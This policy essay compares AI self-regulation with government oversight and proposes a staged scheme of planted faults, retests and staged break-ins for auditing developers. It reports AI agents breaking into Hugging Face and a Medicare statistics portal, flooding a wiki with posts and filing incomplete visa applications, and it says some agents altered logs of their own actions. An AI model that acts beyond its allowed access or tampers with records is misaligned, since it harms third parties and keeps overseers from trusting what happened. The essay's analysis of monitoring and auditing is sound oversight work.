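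In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) takes a similar view, based on the history of finance. He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but doesn't think they can replace public oversight.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is more worried about competition. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss slowing down. Days later, on 15 September, Ferguson said he became suspicious when companies sought regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same criticism. OpenAI's chief lobbyist,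 Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, and some antitrust experts said existing law lets competitors cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

Bessent told a House committee on the same day that large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture", because it would stop innovation. His warning applies to his own plan, which would have given those labs a larger part in setting standards. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that he also accused them of seeking an exemption from liability. OpenAI once backed an Illinois bill to limit liability, but it opposed blanket protection in its June plan. Anthropic wrote in its framework that compliance shouldn't give a company immunity. Amodei's waiver concerned antitrust law rather than liability.

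The coalition fears corrosive capture, in which rules are too weak, while Ferguson and Bessent fear rules that shut out competitors. Strict government standards might satisfy the coalition and still give large companies an advantage. Several plans reduce that advantage by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending would spare most start-ups, and Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. Thomas would have the supervising agency decide who must join, because he expects established companies to set the criteria in their own favor.

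Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because they compete with the largest companies' paid services. Under Thomas's design, American companies could deploy a foreign open-weight model only if it was on a list of models that had passed safety tests. The supervisor would control the list and the public would pay for the tests, so the developers of closed models wouldn't be judging their free competitors. Hassabis's body would also cover open models, but industry would provide most of its money, so Ferguson's objection applies more strongly to it.

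### Congress after the November elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act by the summer of 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

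On 23 July the two helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

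*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two texts. The bill cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public register of large frontier developers. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. These reports could reveal capture before a disaster occurs.

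The bill would let the government halt a dangerous model, according to The News International, and critics say Anthropic's draft would make this much harder. The LessWrong post, however, concludes that under the FRONTIER Act officials could see a lot but act only on large events.

In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar has been working on a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Semafor reported that people on Capitol Hill saw it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text before its public release. Progressives wanted something stricter, and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing his own bill.

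Congress had about three weeks of work left after Thanksgiving, and its priorities were the annual defense bill and government funding that expired on 11 December, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026). Sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This will make it harder for companies to get fewer state duties in exchange for accepting federal ones, because most Democrats have resisted overriding state AI laws, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* notes. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own AI laws, companies will have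 more reason to want a single federal standard and may accept stricter terms to get one.

The new majority can't easily legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes new federal rules, could veto any bill that passed. Democrats also haven't settled who would write an AI bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

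## What an AI delegation would have to show at each stage

A government that wants to rely on developers' own safety staff needs to know how quickly those staff notice trouble and whether they report it. Several 2026 incidents involving agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) provide dates for both.

### How quickly OpenAI noticed and reported

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

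An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to identify its agents' part in it, and the victim noticed first. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out. It acknowledged in its report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

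In a second case, OpenAI was slow to report an intrusion as well as to notice it. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, dates OpenAI's internal record of the incident to 12 August at the latest. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. It took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it.

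OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*).

Some of the evidence favors the company. OpenAI found the intrusion itself, in a review of billions of past agent runs, and Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government was slow too. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

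Outside researchers uncovered a third case, reporting on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The company admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework. Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The framework came with six reports of earlier incidents. OpenAI had discovered some of them on 25 May, 16 weeks before it published them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

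OpenAI now aims to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex cases (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting third parties also follow this slower process, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases where a delay does outsiders the least harm.

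OpenAI may not be the slowest developer to report incidents, since more dates are public for its incidents than for most others'. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. In a case reported in October, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August, according to MeriTalk.

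### Influence over the reporting rules

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry might capture AI regulation. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These were expert opinions, so they suggest where to look for influence but don't measure how often companies succeeded.

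The clearest American evidence of capture from 2026 is that Trump narrowed the June order, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. A company doesn't always benefit when its former staff join the government. Collin Burns reportedly lost his job at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic.

In Australia, official records show contact between OpenAI and the government but not what it achieved. In September 2025, the Department of Finance (2025) prepared a briefing for a meeting with OpenAI that might cover the government's plan for using AI in the public service. In December, OpenAI sent officials a draft announcement for an event the next day, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). IT Brief Australia describes a workshop at which OpenAI staff helped public servants build prototypes.

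If these contacts were meant to win favorable rules, they had limited success. Australia refused OpenAI and Anthropic a copyright exemption for training models. In November 2026, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, including a new AI safety regulator and compulsory reporting with a time limit (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The contacts didn't speed up disclosure either. Australia's deputy prime minister met Altman in September, about a week before the government was formally told of the breach.

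Both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. But a company can support the duty and still try to weaken the details. Australia hasn't decided how long the reporting period will be, and if it began only when a company finished "validating and investigating the facts", the law would have excused much of the Medicare delay. In the United States, OpenAI is working on its own proposals for how developers should report incidents to the government, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI knows the subject well, but it would also have to meet any deadline it proposed.

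### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a disaster and asks for less oversight. If each release has the same independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

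After 30 clean releases, the upper bound on the disaster rate is about 10 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but a developer whose releases had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster would still have about a 4 percent chance of 30 clean releases. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 clean releases, which would take 250 years at one a month.

### Planted faults

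A supervisor can learn more, and much faster, by testing a company's safety team. It could give the team altered models with a known fault, such as a hacking ability that appears only under certain conditions, and count how many the team finds. It could also stage a harmless break-in and time how long the company's monitors take to notice. The team would not know which models or events were planted.

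If the team finds 60 faults out of 60, the same formula puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 5 percent. Planted faults supply many trials in a short time, as daily trading results do for bank supervisors. The supervisor also has to mix in unaltered models, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging every model.

A clean record is evidence about how often disasters happen, while tests with planted faults measure how often the checking team misses a problem. Suppose one model in 50 has a dangerous hidden fault and the team misses 5 percent of such faults. Then one model in 1,000 would get past the team with a fault. But the one-in-50 figure is an assumption that no test of the team can confirm.

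The 5 percent bound is also less reliable than it looks, because it describes the team's performance only on the models it tested. The next model may hide a fault in a way that none of them did. The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because their designers can plant only faults they have thought of.

The 60 faults may also not be 60 independent trials. If they fall into six families of ten, and a team that can find one member of a family can find them all, the test contains only six trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 39 percent. A supervisor should therefore invent different kinds of faults before making more of each kind.

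### A hypothetical scheme for cyber testing

These methods could support a staged scheme for testing whether new models can carry out serious cyberattacks. The scheme below is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. It assumes a new federal law that makes testing compulsory and lets the supervisor delay a release.

| | Parallel run | Random government retests | Audit of the company's process | Partial take-back |
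|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company and supervisor both test every covered model | Company runs 100 tests per model, and the supervisor repeats 20 | Company tests, an auditor examines how, and the supervisor repeats 5 tests per model | Supervisor tests the most capable models, company tests the rest |
| Gate | At most one miss in 93 planted faults, and no understated danger in four models in a row | No serious discrepancy in 300 repeated tests | Final stage, which the company keeps by passing a yearly audit | Authority returns after at least a year and a new parallel run |
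| Evidence | Two sealed sets of results, plus planted faults | Repeated tests that the supervisor picks after the company files its results | Unredacted records, staff interviews and staged break-ins | The supervisor's own tests and new planted faults |
| Who pays | A levy on all covered developers | The levy | The levy, with an auditor the supervisor assigns | The company that lost the authority |
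| Reserved for government | Danger thresholds, planted faults and the power to delay a release | The same, plus the choice of retests | The same, plus the choice of auditor | The same, plus the final test and release decision for the most capable models |
| Automatic trigger | An understated danger restarts the count of four models | A serious discrepancy brings back the parallel run for at least a year | A failed audit brings back the full rate of retests | Applies if an outsider discovers a serious intrusion first, or the company reports one more than 72 hours after finding it |

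During the parallel run, the company and the supervisor would test the same model and file their results before either saw the other's. This would allow a closer comparison than when Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks. The supervisor would publish in advance how large a difference between the two results would count as the company understating a danger.

The supervisor repeats some of the tests on every model instead of all the tests on a few models. A developer may release only five covered models a year, so a sample of one model in five could easily miss the important one. If a company misreported ten of its 100 tests on a model, repeating 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean retests suggest that fewer than 1 percent of the company's results are wrong, provided the errors are independent. At 20 retests per model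 and five models a year, the company would need three years to pass this gate.

The supervisor should also keep its retests secret, as Hassabis proposes for his standards body. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which test designers either publish their questions or withhold them. Withholding them narrowed the gap between a model's scores and its users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation measured satisfaction, not safety, and its designers offer it as a source of hypotheses, but it still gives a supervisor reason to check whether its secret tests measure the right thing.

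The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in suggests what a process audit might look like. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the reviewers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave them more complete data after they pointed out gaps.

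OpenAI cooperated with the reviewers but decided which dates they should examine. The review stopped at 13 July, so it omitted the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what its agents had done. Under the scheme, the supervisor would set the audit's scope. It would also assign the auditor and pay the auditor from the levy, following the Gujarat experiment.

Even a well-designed audit can't yet replace government retests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the two highest are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

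Partial take-back has an automatic trigger and a minimum term to protect it from the kind of lobbying that weakened deterrence in the earlier compliance formula. OpenAI's conduct would have set off the trigger in both the Hugging Face case, where the victim noticed before the company did, and the Medicare case, where the company waited weeks to report.

If the 72 hours start only when a company discovers an intrusion, the company has a reason not to look for one. OpenAI found the Medicare case because it chose to search old records, and a harsh rule could discourage such searches. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would help. Staged break-ins would help more, because a company that had stopped looking would fail to notice them.

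### Could the scheme keep up with AI?

Models change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The scheme partly avoids this problem by judging the company's testers and methods, which last longer than any single model. But the company would still have to update its methods to keep up with its models, and prove itself again each time it did.

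Audits are also less useful when incidents unfold quickly. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that retrospective oversight stops being an effective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. Their research, which Microsoft helped fund, is mostly about firms that use AI, but the argument also applies to developers. The main attack on Hugging Face went from start to peak in less than a week, so a yearly audit could only have explained it afterwards.

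Internal use is a more serious problem. The agents that got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were part of OpenAI's internal work, so a test just before public release would have come too late. The supervisor would have to require the test before a model first gets access to the internet or powerful software tools. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally.

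But a developer may produce many versions of a model during training, and the supervisor can't test them all. For internal use, the scheme would depend on how well the company contains and monitors its models. Staged break-ins are the most useful evidence because they test what failed in July. The gate could, for example, require an alarm within an hour of the start of a staged break-in. OpenAI's monitoring tool took 11 days to raise one after the main attack began.

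The supervisor also needs enough skilled people. If six developers each released five covered models a year, the parallel run alone would require 30 full evaluations a year. An agency of CAISI's size might manage that, but inventing new kinds of planted faults is difficult, and the people best at it may already work for the developers. The Medicare case suggests that the supervisor also needs someone to read incident reports at all hours.

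Another difficulty is that developers use their own models as evaluators. In one project, OpenAI had "AI judges" search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of misaligned behavior. No human team could read that many, so banning the practice would probably make oversight worse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns users of a related tool that it "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity".

If a model and its AI judge come from the same company, they may share blind spots. The judge could then miss a fault in one model after another, and a long record of agreement between them would mean little. The supervisor could use a different company's model for its retests and have people read a random sample of the original records. The tested model must also be unable to change those records, since some agents in the July incident altered the logs of their own actions.

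### What if the gates never open?

Developers could fairly object that gates this strict might keep out good companies. A team that misses only 1 percent of faults has a 55 percent chance of finding 60 out of 60, so almost half would fail. The scheme therefore uses 93 faults and allows one miss. This raises a good team's chance of passing to 76 percent, while a team that misses 5 percent of faults still has only about a 5 percent chance. A good team that fails should get another attempt with new faults, but unlimited attempts would eventually let nearly any team pass.

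The gates could also favor large companies. A developer with one covered model a year would need 15 years to reach 300 retests at the normal rate. The supervisor could shorten this to three years by repeating all 100 tests on each of the developer's models. The levy would spread the extra cost across the industry, so the largest developers would help pay for the retests a smaller competitor needs to qualify.

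If no company passed, the government would have to keep testing every model itself, and its shortage of experts would delay releases. OpenAI's plan for federal testing lets a developer release its model if the agency misses a deadline. A compromise would let the developer release the model after the deadline, but only to a limited group of vetted users until the government finished testing it. The developer would earn some money, and officials would have less reason to stall or to approve a model they had not properly tested.

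If companies fail the test for a stage, they may not be good enough, or the test may be unreasonably hard. The supervisor could find out which by having its own testers take the same test, with faults planted by a separate team. If its testers did no better than the companies' testers, keeping the work in government would cause delay without making it more accurate, though government testers would still have less reason to hide a bad result.
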